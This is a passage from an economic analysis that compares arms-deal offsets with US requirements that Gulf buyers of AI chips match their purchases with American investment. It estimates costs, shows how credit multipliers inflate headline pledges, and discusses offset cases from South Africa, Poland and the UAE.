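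Bargaining over profit is the explanation of arms offsets that fits chips best, though here the seller's government makes the demand rather than the buyer's. Suppose a Gulf company would be willing to pay $1.3 billion for chips that Nvidia sells for $1 billion. The export licence lets the American government claim some of the $300 million difference. A 25% fee would collect $250 million if the buyer bore all of it. The effect of requiring the buyer to match its purchase with American investment, dollar for dollar, is much less predictable. If the buyer invests $1 billion in an American data centre that pays as well as its other investments, it gives up almost nothing. If it would have made the investment anyway, the United States gains nothing either. Matching costs the buyer money only when it has to invest where it would rather not, which helps to explain why a fund might accept a very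 large match without much complaint.

Flamm gives a better reason for the government to take part in the bargaining. A contractor might accept $800 million to license technology that cost taxpayers $4 billion, because it expects to lose less than $800 million in later sales. The country could still lose more than the firm if other American companies were earning money from similar technology. Nvidia's interest in selling a chip may likewise differ from the national interest in where the chip goes. But that is a reason to charge buyers or restrict sales in general, not a particular reason to ask for data centres.

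The third explanation concerns trust. In *Tying Trade Flows*, Marin and Schnitzer (1995) argued that tying two unrelated trade flows can be efficient if it solves moral hazard, meaning the temptation to cheat when the other side cannot check, and makes heavily indebted countries creditworthy again. For example, a poor country that buys industrial machinery may worry that the seller will send outdated equipment, and the seller may worry about payment. If the seller also has to buy the country's goods in later years, each side has something to lose by cheating. In a separate paper, Marin applied the idea to "hold-up", in which one party waits until the other has sunk money into a project and then demands better terms. The tie works as a commitment against such renegotiation.

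Chip exports have serious problems of this kind. American officials cannot easily see what happens to chips, or who uses them, once they reach a foreign data centre. American courts and sanctions can reach Emirati investments in the United States, so those investments could in principle act as a security deposit for good behaviour. The UAE would have some security too, since American companies own data centres on its territory. However, no published term makes an Emirati investor forfeit anything if chips are diverted to China. Matching may also make hold-up worse for the buyer, because a country that has built data centres at home will need more American chips to keep them up to date, and Washington could also threaten its American assets. The buyers aren't short of credit, so Marin and Schnitzer's point about indebted countries doesn't apply.

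The last explanation is insurance. Kanniainen and Lehtonen argue that a government may demand a direct offset to make sure it can use its weapons in a crisis. Complex weapons need constant maintenance. The B-2 bomber, an extreme case, once required 124 hours of maintenance for each hour of flight. A country that assembles its own fighters learns to repair them, as Finland did with its F-18s, and depends less on foreign technicians who may not be available in a war.

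Kanniainen and Lehtonen put the argument in a formal model. National security is S = αn + βq, where n is the number of weapons, q is the value of the offset, and α and β measure how much each contributes. The buyer announces its offset demand, then bargains over the unit price p, and finally decides how many weapons to buy, at a net cost of n(p − q). They solve these steps in reverse order, so that each decision takes account of the later ones. The offset makes the buyer want more weapons, but the seller expects this and charges a higher price. Kanniainen and Lehtonen call this the "absence of a free lunch". A buyer may still want the offset because it provides insurance that no insurance company sells.

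The model shows how insurance could justify an offset, but it doesn't test whether actual offsets provide that insurance. The equation assumes that an offset adds to security whenever β is positive, but a shrimp farm built as an offset adds very little. The insurance argument is strongest for local maintenance and assembly and mostly fails for indirect offsets.

For AI chips, the insurance is in the wrong country. A Gulf government worried about its supply would want spare chips or a repair facility at home, but matching gives it a share of a data centre in the United States. A more useful, though minor, result of the model is that if a weapon is valuable enough, the buyer does best to demand no offset, because it wants a large order and doesn't want to raise the weapon's price. That would be consistent with the reported terms of the Gulf deals, which don't require an offset from Nvidia.

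### Which predictions carry over

The prediction that the buyer pays still holds. In an offset, the buyer pays through the price of the weapon, and the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* records a finding that this may reduce the amount of equipment a country can afford. Under matching, the buyer's side owes the money from the start. This makes the cost easier to see, but its size depends on the return on the investment. The buyer also goes without the domestic factory that an offset can bring, however disappointing that factory might be.

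Inflated credit also seems likely in investment-for-compute deals. Any obligation expressed in dollars needs rules about which dollars count, and both sides of a matching deal benefit from generous rules because the investor meets its obligation more cheaply and American officials can announce a larger sum. Arms buyers and sellers have similar incentives. An offset authority can publish its multipliers, but the UAE deal has no published rules for credit.

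Investment-for-compute bargains probably have a bigger problem than arms offsets with investment that would have happened anyway. Many countries demand offsets because foreign firms aren't otherwise investing in the industries they want to build. The United States asks for investment in data centres, where American companies are already spending heavily and a sovereign wealth fund might well invest without any obligation. A matched data centre in the United States is much more likely to succeed commercially than an offset project, which may fail because the local economy cannot support it, but it is harder to prove that the match caused the investment.

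The comparison fails most clearly on technology transfer. Brauer and Dunne found that offsets seldom transferred significant technology to buyers. The usual explanations are that sellers don't want to create competitors or that local firms can't absorb what they receive. A matching obligation includes no promise of technology for the seller to break. The buyer may still learn something from running the chips or working with American cloud companies, but that opportunity comes from the sale rather than the match. The old American worry that offsets build up foreign competitors therefore applies to the export itself.

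Matching carries a risk of corruption, as arms offsets do, but the risk moves from the buying country to the United States. Officials in the buying country award offset contracts and approve offset projects, so a firm that wants favours has to seek them there. Under matching, the valuable decisions are American licences and exemptions. MGX, an Abu Dhabi company, won favourable treatment in the July 2026 rule. It had already used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. These events don't prove that anyone traded a favour, but they show that American export decisions now offer the opportunity.

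### Whether matching contradicts American policy

The US government has disliked offsets for almost half a century. In the 1970s the Defense Department guaranteed some of the offset promises that American firms made to foreign buyers, but this proved costly and it stopped in 1978. A 1988 law required the president to negotiate with countries that demanded offsets. The official view that offsets are inefficient dates from a 1990 presidential policy and originally applied only to "certain offsets". When Congress wrote the policy into law in 1992, it put the defence secretary in charge of talks with other countries on limiting the harm offsets cause.

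In 1999 Congress found that offset demands often distorted the prices of defence contracts, could particularly hurt small and medium-sized businesses, and might make the United States dependent on foreign suppliers for parts of its own weapons. It also accepted that a ban by the United States alone might be impractical and would severely hurt American arms exporters. The US government still objects to offsets. The US Trade Representative's 2025 list of foreign trade barriers included South Korea's defence offsets for the first time (Yang, 2025, *"Demands for Technology Transfer Are Unfair," Says Trade Barriers Report*). The Bureau of Industry and Security remains part of the interagency team that consults other governments about limiting offsets.

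Investment matching doesn't appear to violate the wording of this policy. The 1992 ban covers only offsets on sales of defence goods or services to foreign governments. The 1999 act defines an offset as a benefit that a foreign government receives for buying military goods. Commercial AI chips are not usually military goods, and matching commits foreign investors to bring benefits to the United States. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement bans offsets outside the arms trade, but it is aimed at governments that buy, so it fits matching just as poorly.

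The principle is harder to reconcile. Taylor quotes an official explanation that offsets amount to "direct government intervention in the marketplace", and requiring buyers of American chips to invest in American data centres is plainly also such an intervention. If a shrimp farm is an inefficient addition to a radar sale, adding a data centre to a chip sale needs further justification. An official could answer that the government already intervenes in chip exports for security reasons, so there is no free market to distort. That justifies requiring a licence but does little to justify requiring the investment.

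The policy is more consistent if its main purpose is to protect American industry. Washington would then oppose offsets because they send work abroad and demand matching because it brings investment home. Even on offsets, the government has sometimes put other interests first. Hobbs found that presidents were more likely to consider an exception when American firms faced foreign competition for a major contract, and that they used offsets to strengthen partners and improve relations with them. Arms export policy has also become more like matching. A Congressional Research Service report, summarised by Legis1 in July 2026, describes two executive orders that tie arms sales to allies' defence budgets and to the health of American factories.

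This approach makes it harder for the United States to argue against other countries' offsets. An American negotiator who asks South Korea to drop its offsets now has to explain why the United States may demand investment in exchange for chips. Taylor raised a similar worry about Maryland, which in 1990 began using its own purchases from foreign companies to reduce local firms' offset obligations. The programme cost very little to run, but it might have encouraged other countries to demand larger offsets.

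### How good the offset evidence is

Most of the evidence on offsets comes from case studies. The standard collection, Brauer and Dunne's *Arms Trade and Economic Development* (2004), has no chapter on a Gulf state. *Defense offsets and political leverage* draws on India and Malaysia to argue that indirect offsets keep buyers in a weak position in the arms trade. Studies like these can show in detail how an offset went wrong, but not how often offsets go wrong, particularly if researchers are drawn to large or scandalous deals.

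Secrecy makes the data on offsets worse. According to Kanniainen and Lehtonen, there are no international statistics on whether offsets are worth their cost, no public data on what it costs firms to fulfil them, and few evaluations of national policies. To judge a single deal, a researcher would need to know what the weapon would have cost without the offset, whether the seller would have invested in the country anyway, and what else the government could have done with the money. Firms rarely publish prices for the same contract with and without an offset, and the Norwegian rule prevented bidders from even stating the difference.

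Some evidence favours offsets. An audit by PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the Netherlands had gained on balance from its offset agreements, and a study of three Norwegian defence firms concluded that offsets had helped them enter foreign markets. Both countries already had capable industries, and three firms are a small sample. These findings are compatible with Brauer and Dunne's conclusion that offsets do not generally promote economic development, but they make it hard to argue that offsets always fail.

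The evidence for theories of why offsets exist is limited. Marin used the same 230 countertrade contracts for both the monopoly explanation and the hold-up explanation, so data consistent with one does little to rule out the other. The contracts date from 1984 to 1988 and involve developing countries and planned economies. These countries were often short of hard currency, whereas Abu Dhabi's investment funds have trouble finding enough places to put their money.

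The evidence about incentives in arms offsets is more useful than the averages for predicting what matching will do. The parties to a chip deal have reasons to overstate the investment and to count projects already under way, whichever direction the money flows. But the average offset obligation is no guide to the right match ratio, and the failure of offsets to create an arms industry in a developing country is very weak evidence about whether a data centre in Texas will find customers.

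## What a matching requirement costs and who pays

The cost of an obligation is the difference in price between a purchase with it and the same purchase without it. If a government could buy a radar for $1 billion without an offset but pays $1.1 billion with one, the offset adds a 10% premium. This is a gross cost, because the government may get something useful for its $100 million, such as a repair workshop. It is worse off only if everything the offset brings is worth less than the premium.

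### How much offsets add to arms prices

*Economische compensaties bij legeraankopen* (Moerman, 2001) records how Belgian economists, arms firms and officials debated the premium that offsets add to the price of equipment. They spoke in April 2001 before a parliamentary committee on military purchases. Wally Struys, an economist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, considered offsets a bad bargain for the country overall and said they made equipment more expensive than buying it off the shelf. A defence industry speaker said Struys had estimated the premium at 15% to 30%. GRIP, a Belgian peace research group, cited a premium of 20% to 30% on some contracts, partly because labour cost more in Belgium than in the large countries that supplied its weapons.

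The industry speaker thought such figures impossible. He took an offset package worth 70% of the contract, in which direct offsets, the Belgian-made parts of the weapon, made up 31.5 percentage points. He assumed that the rest added nothing to the price, mainly because a contractor that chooses its own partners pays them the market rate, so the Belgian-made parts had to account for the whole premium. If the premium was 30% of the contract, those parts must have cost about twice what the contractor would have spent on making them itself. If it was 15%, they must have cost about one and a half times as much. He argued that no firm would put such prices in a competitive bid, and kept halving the premium until the parts looked reasonably priced, at about 4%.

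His argument is a good reason to doubt 30% as an average. But he estimated what firms would tolerate rather than measuring what they charged, and competition restrains them less than he suggested. If a buyer demands local production from every bidder, no bidder can win by leaving it out. One outside figure does support him, the Pentagon's acknowledgment in July 1999 that foreign governments would pay 3% to 6% extra on arms sales through the US government that involved offsets.

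*An Analysis of Second-Tier Arms Producing Countries Offset Policies* (Confer 2008), a US Air Force thesis, collects more estimates from a US interagency team, Bulgin, the economists Stephen Martin and Keith Hartley, and Ann Markusen, whose figure covers only administration. Kanniainen and Lehtonen cite another estimate by Eriksson and colleagues, who studied offsets for the European Defence Agency in 2007.

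| Estimate by | What it covers | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Struys, as the industry speaker cited him | Belgian purchases | 15–30% |
| GRIP | Some Belgian contracts | 20–30% |
| Belgian defence industry | Belgian purchases | About 4% |
| Pentagon | Sales through the US government | 3–6% |
| US interagency team | US arms exports | 15–30% |
| Martin and Hartley | Purchases with offsets, against comparable ones without | 14.4% on average |
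| Bulgin | Contract prices | 3–5% |
| Markusen | Administration of offsets only | 7–10% |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Direct cost in European Defence Agency countries | 5–10% |

These figures cannot all describe the same deals, since Markusen's estimate for administration alone is higher than Bulgin's for the entire premium. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences between deals, since assembling a few dozen fighters in a new plant costs far more than ordering brackets from a factory that already makes them. Some of it also reflects who made the estimates. In Belgium, the low figure came from firms that got some of their business from offsets, and the high ones came from critics of the system. A premium of 5% to 15% seems a fair working guess, with more where local production is difficult.

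Research on other countries does little to narrow the range. According to Confer, Elisabeth Sköns, who has studied offsets in Finland and Sweden, wrote in 2002 that little was known about their actual, as opposed to expected, economic effects. *Offset in a Post-Brexit World* (Matthews and Anicetti, 2022) cites work by Stefan Markowski and Peter Hall on Australia, which announced in the 1990s that it was abandoning offsets because they were not meeting their objectives. That is a judgement about the benefits and includes no estimate of the price. Although Britain had an offset policy from 1990 to 2012, the UK government was still asking for evidence to help ministers decide whether to have one in its *Defence Industrial Strategy (DIS) Offset Written Consultation* (2025).

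### How the cost disappears from view

Offsets raise costs for several reasons, according to the studies Confer reviewed. The seller has to find new suppliers in the buying country, and these may be less efficient than its usual ones. It has to negotiate the package and then manage it for years. If it hands over technology, it wants payment for the future sales it may lose. Splitting production between two plants also makes each part more expensive, because neither plant gets the full benefit of a long production run.

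The buyer seldom sees these costs on an invoice, and the way governments score bids can increase them. When the Czech government was choosing a fighter jet in 1999, it gave offsets 50% of the marks, technical requirements 30% and price 20%. A gain in the offset score therefore counted two and a half times as much as an equal gain in the price score, so a bidder had good reason to offer a larger package and charge for it. Turkey gives offsets 40%, according to Matthews and Anicetti, and Moerman records a Portuguese tender that gave them 24%.

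Sometimes the seller can absorb the cost. The National Academies' *Trends and Challenges in Aerospace Offsets* (1999) describes an industry with a very large initial investment and falling unit costs after that. Suppose a fighter sells for $100 million, and building one more costs $70 million because the firm has already paid for the design and the factory. The firm can spend $10 million on offsets and still earn $20 million. It may gladly accept that deal, since most arms-producing countries need exports to keep their production lines running, as *Defense offsets and political leverage* points out. Large exporters can also make offset work cheaper by specialising. The French company Thales, which owed €2.9 billion of offsets at the end of 1998, had a subsidiary for indirect offsets that handled enough business to pay for itself.

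Even then the offset isn't free for the buyer. A firm willing to give up $10 million of profit to win the order could have taken $10 million off the price instead. The buyer loses that discount, but a comparison with the list price would show no premium, which is one reason to be wary of the lowest estimates. Another is that indirect offsets can be cheap because the seller gets credit for business it would have done anyway, and so has no extra cost to pass on. GRIP told the Belgian committee that it was extremely hard to tell whether an export order resulted from an offset or would have come without one.

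Belgium's defence ministry paid the whole premium, although creating jobs was an economic policy. Struys told the hearing that he wanted the economic and employment ministries to share it. He also complained that pursuing offsets had led Belgium to buy equipment that was not its armed forces' first priority, a loss that no estimate of the premium includes.

### Whether matching doubles the price of chips

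Few of these costs would arise under investment matching, because the same factories would still make the chips, no new subcontractors would need training, and the match itself would transfer no technology. There would be some administrative costs, but the main cost would come from putting money somewhere the investor would not have chosen. The arms premiums therefore can't simply be applied to chips.

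A match ratio of 1 would double the cash a chip buyer needs, so a company buying $10 billion of chips would have to find $20 billion. 3DTested claims that matching would therefore effectively double the cost of chips, but the second $10 billion buys an asset, such as a share in an American data centre, that pays an income and can later be sold. The match therefore costs the company the difference between the return on that asset and the return it could have earned elsewhere at the same risk.

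The burden of the match, as a share of the chip price, is then

burden = m × s × A × a

where m is the match ratio, s is the yearly return shortfall, A is the annuity factor and a is the share of the investment that is additional. The annuity factor converts a yearly loss over several years into a single sum today. For T years at a discount rate r, it is

A = [1 − 1/(1 + r)^T] ÷ r

The additional share belongs in the formula because an investor loses nothing by making an investment it would have made anyway.

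Suppose, using invented numbers, that a buyer imports $10 billion of chips at a match ratio of 1, so it must invest $10 billion in America. For ten years, that investment earns 2 percentage points a year less than the buyer's best alternative. The shortfall is $200 million a year, or $2 billion over the decade. At a discount rate of 8%, the annuity factor is 6.71, so if the whole investment is additional, the burden is about $1.34 billion in present value, or 13% of the price of the chips. If only 40% is additional, the burden falls to about $540 million, or 5%.

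The result depends heavily on the shortfall:

| Yearly return shortfall | Burden if 40% is additional | Burden if all is additional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| 1 point | 3% | 7% |
| 2 points | 5% | 13% |
| 5 points | 13% | 34% |
| 14.9 points | 40% | 100% |

For matching to double the effective price of chips, the matched investment's return would have to fall short by almost 15 percentage points a year for ten years. An investor whose alternative paid 8% would have to lose nearly 7% of its stake every year on the American data centre. At an 8% discount rate, an asset that performs so badly is worth nothing on the day the investor buys it, so matching doubles the price only if the matched investment is worthless.

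An additional investment can cost the investor little. A fund that slightly prefers a data centre in France to one in Texas could switch to Texas at very little cost, and the United States would gain the whole investment. The shortfall measures the investor's loss from switching, so it can be small even when the additional share, which measures how much the investor changes its plans, is large.

The formula assumes that the investor gets its capital back after ten years. But the data centre could sell for less than the investor paid, because much of the money in an AI data centre goes on equipment that dates quickly. A $3 billion loss on the sale would add $1.39 billion in present value to the burden, roughly doubling it. The formula also leaves out the risk of owning data centres in both countries. A Gulf investor with data centres at home and matching ones in America would lose on both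 if demand for AI computing fell, so it ought to want a higher return on the American ones than an investor with no other stake in AI.

The burden depends on how the obligation is worded. If the UAE has to match the capacity of its data centres, not just the price of the chips, a $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of chips gives a match ratio of about 1.67, assuming similar prices in the two countries. If all the investment is additional and the other inputs are unchanged, the burden rises from 13% to 22%. But if a market-rate loan to an American developer counted towards the match, there might be no shortfall.

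A rough comparison with arms deals requires dividing the premium by the size of the offset obligation. *Defense offsets and political leverage* reports that American arms firms agreed to offsets worth 64% of the contract on average between 2000 and 2021. At that level, a 10% premium on the contract costs the buyer about 16 cents for each dollar of offset. The chip buyer in the invented example gives up 13 cents for each dollar of matched investment. The two figures are close only because of the inputs chosen, but they suggest that a fully additional match could cost about as much per dollar as an ordinary offset.

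Someone else may gain what the buyer loses. If a foreign fund accepts 2 points less than it could earn elsewhere because it is lending cheaply to an American developer, the developer gets the benefit. If the return is low because too many investors are building data centres in the same place, much of the money is wasted. A 13.4% fee on the chips would cost the buyer the same $1.34 billion, and all of it would go to the US Treasury.

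### Who bears the burden

The buyer may be able to pass some of the cost of a matching requirement to the chip company by demanding a lower price, just as an arms firm passes the cost of an offset to its customer by charging a higher one. In Kanniainen and Lehtonen's model, the price depends partly on each side's bargaining power, and the same should hold for chips. How the cost is split should therefore depend less on who formally owes the investment than on which side can more easily walk away.

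A seller with market power charges well above its costs, so it can cut its price and still make a profit. In the simplest textbook case, a single seller faces demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, and each extra chip costs the same to make. The seller then earns the most by absorbing half of any burden placed on its customers. Absorbing more would give up too much profit on each chip, and absorbing less would lose too many sales. With a burden of 13%, Nvidia would cut its price by between 6% and 7%, and the buyer would bear the rest. Real demand doesn't follow a straight line, so half is only a guide. Nvidia might also absorb a little more than the textbook seller, since the matching data centre in the United States is likely to need its chips.

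That calculation assumes that Nvidia can make as many chips as customers want. If chips are scarce and other customers will take every one at full price, Nvidia has no reason to offer a discount to a buyer with a matching obligation, so the buyer bears the whole burden. It may still buy the chips. A company willing to pay $1.3 billion for chips priced at $1 billion gains $300 million before the burden, and a burden of $134 million leaves it with $166 million. Matching then takes part of the buyer's gain without changing who gets the chips. If the burden exceeds 30% of the chips' price, the company drops out and another customer gets them.

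The licence can also create scarcity. If Washington allows a country fewer chips than its companies want, while Nvidia has plenty to sell, Nvidia could charge that country more. A matching obligation uses up some of the money buyers would have paid for the chips, so Nvidia may lose a price increase it could have made. Nobody would notice the loss, because the invoice price would stay the same.

Buyers have a much stronger position when other suppliers exist. Arms buyers can threaten to take their order to a competitor, and so could a chip buyer if a Chinese system did the same work at a similar cost. Suppose the Chinese system cost 5% more than Nvidia's, including the work of rewriting the buyer's software. The buyer would then accept a matching requirement that added up to 5% to the cost of buying from Nvidia. If the requirement added 13%, the buyer would leave unless Nvidia cut its price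 by about 8% or Washington relaxed the terms. Huawei's small offer to Emirati customers in 2025 suggests that switching was not yet realistic for a very large data centre, though it may already be for a ministry that needs a few hundred chips.

Matthews and Anicetti find that arms buyers also get better packages from sellers when they place larger orders. A large chip order gives a buyer influence over Nvidia. But under the draft rule of March 2026, it would have counted against the buyer at the licensing office, because the rule considered investment only for orders of 200,000 chips or more.

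### A wealth fund and a country that must borrow

The same match ratio can cost one country little and another a lot. A sovereign wealth fund already owns foreign assets and needs somewhere to put new money, so it can meet an obligation by selling bonds to buy a stake in a data centre, or by bringing forward a planned investment. Its shortfall is the gap between two reasonable investments, and much of what it counts towards the match may not be additional. With a shortfall of 2 points and an additional share of 40%, it bears the 5% cost in the example. Where one party owns the chips and another makes the investment, as in the UAE deal, the chip buyer may not bear even that, because the cost, like the Belgian premium, may fall on a different budget from the one that benefits.

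A poorer government has no such fund and has to borrow. Suppose it pays 11% on its debt and earns 6% on the American data centre. Its shortfall is 5 points, and the whole investment is additional, since a government that borrows at 11% would not otherwise build data centres in the United States. At the same 8% discount rate, the burden is 34% of the price of the chips, more than six times the fund's. These inputs are also invented, but there is little doubt that the poorer government would bear the larger burden.

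Besides the interest it adds, an extra $10 billion of debt can make lenders nervous and raise the rate on a government's other borrowing, or use up credit it needed for power stations. The tied trade that Marin and Schnitzer studied could make an indebted country more creditworthy, but a matching obligation would leave it deeper in debt, with a foreign asset that creditors might value at less than the government paid. Some governments would decide they could not afford the chips.

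Washington could reduce the difference by letting an American cloud company meet the obligation on a poorer country's behalf. But if the company counted data centres it was already building in the United States, the match would achieve almost nothing, even though it would add little cost. Lowering the match ratio would be a more honest way to reduce the difference. To bring the borrowing government's burden down from 34% to the wealth fund's 5%, the ratio would have to be about 0.16, or 16 cents of investment in the United States per dollar of chips.

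## How much of the promised investment is real and new

Both the burden of a matching requirement and its value to the United States depend on how much of the investment is additional. Announcements seldom help determine this because they give only the total, or headline pledge. Three other amounts need to be distinguished from it: the credited value, which is how much the responsible authority has deducted from the obligation so far; the money spent, which is what the investor has paid out; and the additional investment, which is the part of that spending that would not have happened without the obligation.

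### From $10 billion to $1.2 billion

Suppose a foreign fund pledges $10 billion of investment, and the authority applies a multiplier of 2 to data centres. The fund can meet the whole pledge by spending $5 billion on them. It delivers only 80% of that, so it spends $4 billion and earns $8 billion of credit. But it had planned $2.8 billion of that spending before anyone mentioned an obligation, so only the other $1.2 billion, or 30%, is new.

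| Quantity | Amount | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline pledge | $10 billion | The announcement |
| Credited value | $8 billion | The authority's records |
| Money spent | $4 billion | The investor's accounts |
| Additional investment | $1.2 billion | Nowhere; it has to be estimated |

As a formula,

additional investment = P ÷ k × d × a

where P is the pledge, k the multiplier, d the share delivered and a the additional share. None of the three discounts is extreme, but together they remove 88% of the headline. The last one is the hardest to pin down because it depends on what the fund would have done in a world without the deal.

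Even the $1.2 billion may overstate what the United States gains. If the fund buys shares from an American owner, foreign money enters the country, but nothing new is built unless the seller reinvests the proceeds there. If the fund finances a data centre that an American bank would otherwise have financed, the fund's investment is additional, but the data centre would have been built anyway. If the fund brings a 2030 project forward to 2027, the country gains by having it three years earlier, but it gains less than it would from a project that would otherwise never have happened.

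### Multipliers and banked credits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) illustrates multipliers with a $1 million arms sale that carries a 120% offset obligation, so the seller owes $1.2 million in offsets. The buyer's government offers a multiplier of six for a technology it badly wants, and the seller meets the whole obligation by transferring $200,000 worth of that technology. A report that the country obtained offsets worth 120% of the contract would overstate the actual activity sixfold.

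Hobbs reports multipliers from 0.1 in Norway to 20 in Finland. At 0.1, a seller that spends $1 million gets only $100,000 of credit, which discourages the project. Hobbs also quotes a practitioner's example in which a government gives ten dollars of credit for every dollar of orders placed with a local machine shop. The seller's spending on hotels, rental cars and flights on the national airline could also count, but only dollar for dollar.

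A multiplier can serve a legitimate purpose. A country may gain more from $200,000 worth of the right technology than from $1.2 million of orders for goods that its factories were already selling. The multiplier reflects what the government values and gives the seller a reason to find out what that is. It becomes a problem when officials add up the credits and present the total as money.

The best public data come from a December 2016 report by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which covers 14,700 offset transactions by American arms firms from 1993 to 2015. The transactions had an actual value of $75.6 billion and a credited value of $88.8 billion, so the average dollar earned about $1.18 of credit. Only 12% of transactions had a multiplier above 1, meaning they were credited at more than their actual value. The average is low mainly because ordinary purchases and subcontracts, which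 make up most of the total, seldom earned extra credit.

| Type of offset | Actual value | Credited value | Credit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | $29.3 billion | $31.2 billion | $1.06 |
| Subcontracting | $15.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.13 |
| Technology transfer | $13.5 billion | $16.3 billion | $1.20 |
| Training | $1.9 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.65 |
| Investment | $2.2 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.70 |
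| All types, including others | $75.6 billion | $88.8 billion | $1.18 |

Of these types, investment is the closest to a matching obligation, and its credit was the most inflated. Foreign governments applied a multiplier above 1 to 106 of the 337 investments, compared with 510 of the 6,858 purchases. In 1999, nine investments worth $28.5 million earned $219 million of credit, almost eight times their value. This inflation had mostly disappeared by 2015, when investments worth $134 million earned about $140 million of credit. Investment made up only 3% of the actual value of all offsets over the period. The arms trade therefore shows that governments can credit investment at far more than its value, but it provides little evidence about investment on the scale that the Gulf states have promised.

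These figures don't measure how many promises firms kept. Over the same 23 years, firms signed offset agreements worth $110.9 billion and earned credits equal to 80% of that. Some of the credits were for agreements signed before 1993, and many of the later agreements still had years to run, so the 80% is not a delivery rate.

Credits can also come from past work. In an earlier report in the series, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the real fulfilment of an offset may differ from the stated percentage because of "banked credits", which a government grants for work that the firm has already done in the country. Suppose a firm owes $500 million on a new sale and has $200 million banked. The new sale will bring at most $300 million of new activity, although the announced figure will be $500 million. Banking gives a firm that expects to sell more weapons later a reason to keep investing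 between sales, but the new deal did not cause the investment that was already banked.

### South Africa's 1999 arms package

In 1999 South Africa agreed to buy fighter and trainer aircraft, helicopters, submarines and warships from European companies for about R30 billion. Botha's *Offsetting the costs of SA's strategic defence package* puts the promised offsets at more than 400% of the value of the weapons. The government spoke of about R104 billion in benefits and some 65,000 jobs, in a country with very high unemployment. R104 billion is about 350% of R30 billion, so Botha's figure presumably counts the benefits, the weapons or both differently.

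No arms company would hand over R4 for every R1 it received, so the sums make sense only because of what South Africa agreed to count. The trade department, which ran the civilian half of the programme, gave suppliers credit for a project's sales and exports as well as for the money they invested. For example, a supplier that put R100 million into a factory with sales of R80 million a year could claim R500 million after five years, made up of R100 million of investment and R400 million of sales. That is five rands of credit for each rand invested, before any multiplier.

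Sales benefit an economy, and counting them rewards suppliers for backing businesses that survive. But sales revenue isn't money the supplier brought into the country. Most of it pays for materials and wages, and some of the customers would otherwise have bought from another South African firm. Botha, a former defence industry manager, described the benefits that could come if the agreements were "fully realised", but that is a demanding condition.

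Later inquiries did not settle how much of what was promised was delivered. In 2011 President Jacob Zuma appointed a commission under Judge Willie Seriti to investigate the arms package. It concluded that the expected offsets had substantially materialised, but in 2019 the High Court set aside its findings because the commission had failed to investigate properly. The main official finding in favour of the offsets therefore carries very little weight, and the 65,000 jobs remain a forecast, though the ruling doesn't prove that the offsets failed.

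### Poland's F-16s

When Poland bought 48 F-16 fighters for $3.5 billion, the claimed value of the offset package grew while the list of projects shrank. A 1999 law required offsets worth at least 100% of the contract, and a bidder that fell short could lose the order. Dassault, the French maker of the Mirage, offered less than 70%. Hobbs treats this shortfall as the reason Poland ruled out the Mirage, although Dassault stayed in the contest until the final decision. By 2002 each of the three bidding teams valued its own offsets at more than $10 billion, but Poland assessed all three at less.

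In November 2002 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, offered 86 projects worth $9.3 billion. The final agreement of April 2003 contained only 44, but Poland valued them at $12.6 billion, or 3.6 times the price of the aircraft. The average value per project rose from $108 million to $287 million. Hobbs attributes the higher valuation to multipliers. Dropping smaller projects could also explain some of the rise in the average, but not the rise in the total.

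The published totals aren't enough to determine how much Lockheed had to spend. The package required $6.3 billion of real activity if the average multiplier was 2, but about $3.2 billion, less than Poland paid for the aircraft, if it was 4. Lockheed had entered the final talks aiming to reduce its obligation to $3.5 billion, multipliers included. A larger official total may not have troubled the company if it came with generous multipliers, and it helped Polish ministers present the deal favorably. Charles Wessner told the House Armed Services Committee in 2004 that there was "nothing more misleading than offset percentages".

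Some of the money may also have been Poland's own. Pentagon guidance from 1999 allowed American firms to include all their offset costs in the price of government-run arms sales like this one, and Poland had a $3.8 billion American loan, repayable over fifteen years, to cover the purchase. The investment could therefore have included money that Poland borrowed to pay Lockheed's offset charges.

There is one small sign that the deal moved real work. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in June 2004, a Connecticut representative described a call from a constituent who faced a layoff at Pratt & Whitney, an engine supplier for the F-16. The company said the layoffs had "something to do with offsets in Poland". This is only an anecdote from a politician who opposed offsets, but a job lost in Connecticut because of a Polish offset is better evidence of additional work in Poland than any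 total of offset credits.

### How much Emirati money is in the United States

The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge is hard to judge because official figures for what the Emiratis already own in the United States differ by a factor of about thirty, even though the US government collects detailed statistics on foreign investment.

The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register gave no source for its figure of over $1 trillion of direct investment. SelectUSA (2026), another part of the Commerce Department, which works to attract foreign investors, publishes much smaller figures. Its March fact sheet put the stock of Emirati direct investment at $35.3 billion at the end of 2024. The August edition revised this to $33.6 billion and gave $33.8 billion for the end of 2025. New direct investment during 2025 was $1.04 billion.

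Most other sources support the small figure. The White House fact sheet announcing the May 2025 deals, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals*, gives $35 billion for 2023. In May 2026, the Emirati investment ministry referred to more than $35 billion of investment stock, according to Zawya (2026). But the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Emirati direct investments have exceeded $1 trillion, and describes the $1.4 trillion as a further sum. The two ministries' figures differ by about as much as those in the two American documents.

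The trillion cannot be direct investment as American statisticians define it. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026), foreign direct investment in the United States totaled $5.86 trillion at the end of 2025. Japan, the largest investor, had $827 billion when holdings were assigned to their ultimate owners. If the UAE had over $1 trillion, it would be well ahead of Japan, and the bureau would have missed about 97% of its holdings.

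A broader definition could explain much of the gap. Direct investment normally means owning at least 10% of a company's voting shares. It excludes smaller shareholdings, government bonds and most money placed in funds run by others. Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds together hold well over $1 trillion of assets, a good part of it in American markets, and much of that falls outside the definition. The bureau also values direct investment at historical cost, so an asset that has tripled in price still counts at its purchase price.

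Investment routed through other countries is a less promising explanation. SelectUSA's stock figure counts a holding as Emirati if the owner at the top of the chain is Emirati, even if the money came through Luxembourg. The figure does miss Emirati money, though, when an American fund manager is at the top of the chain and the Emirati fund is one of its clients.

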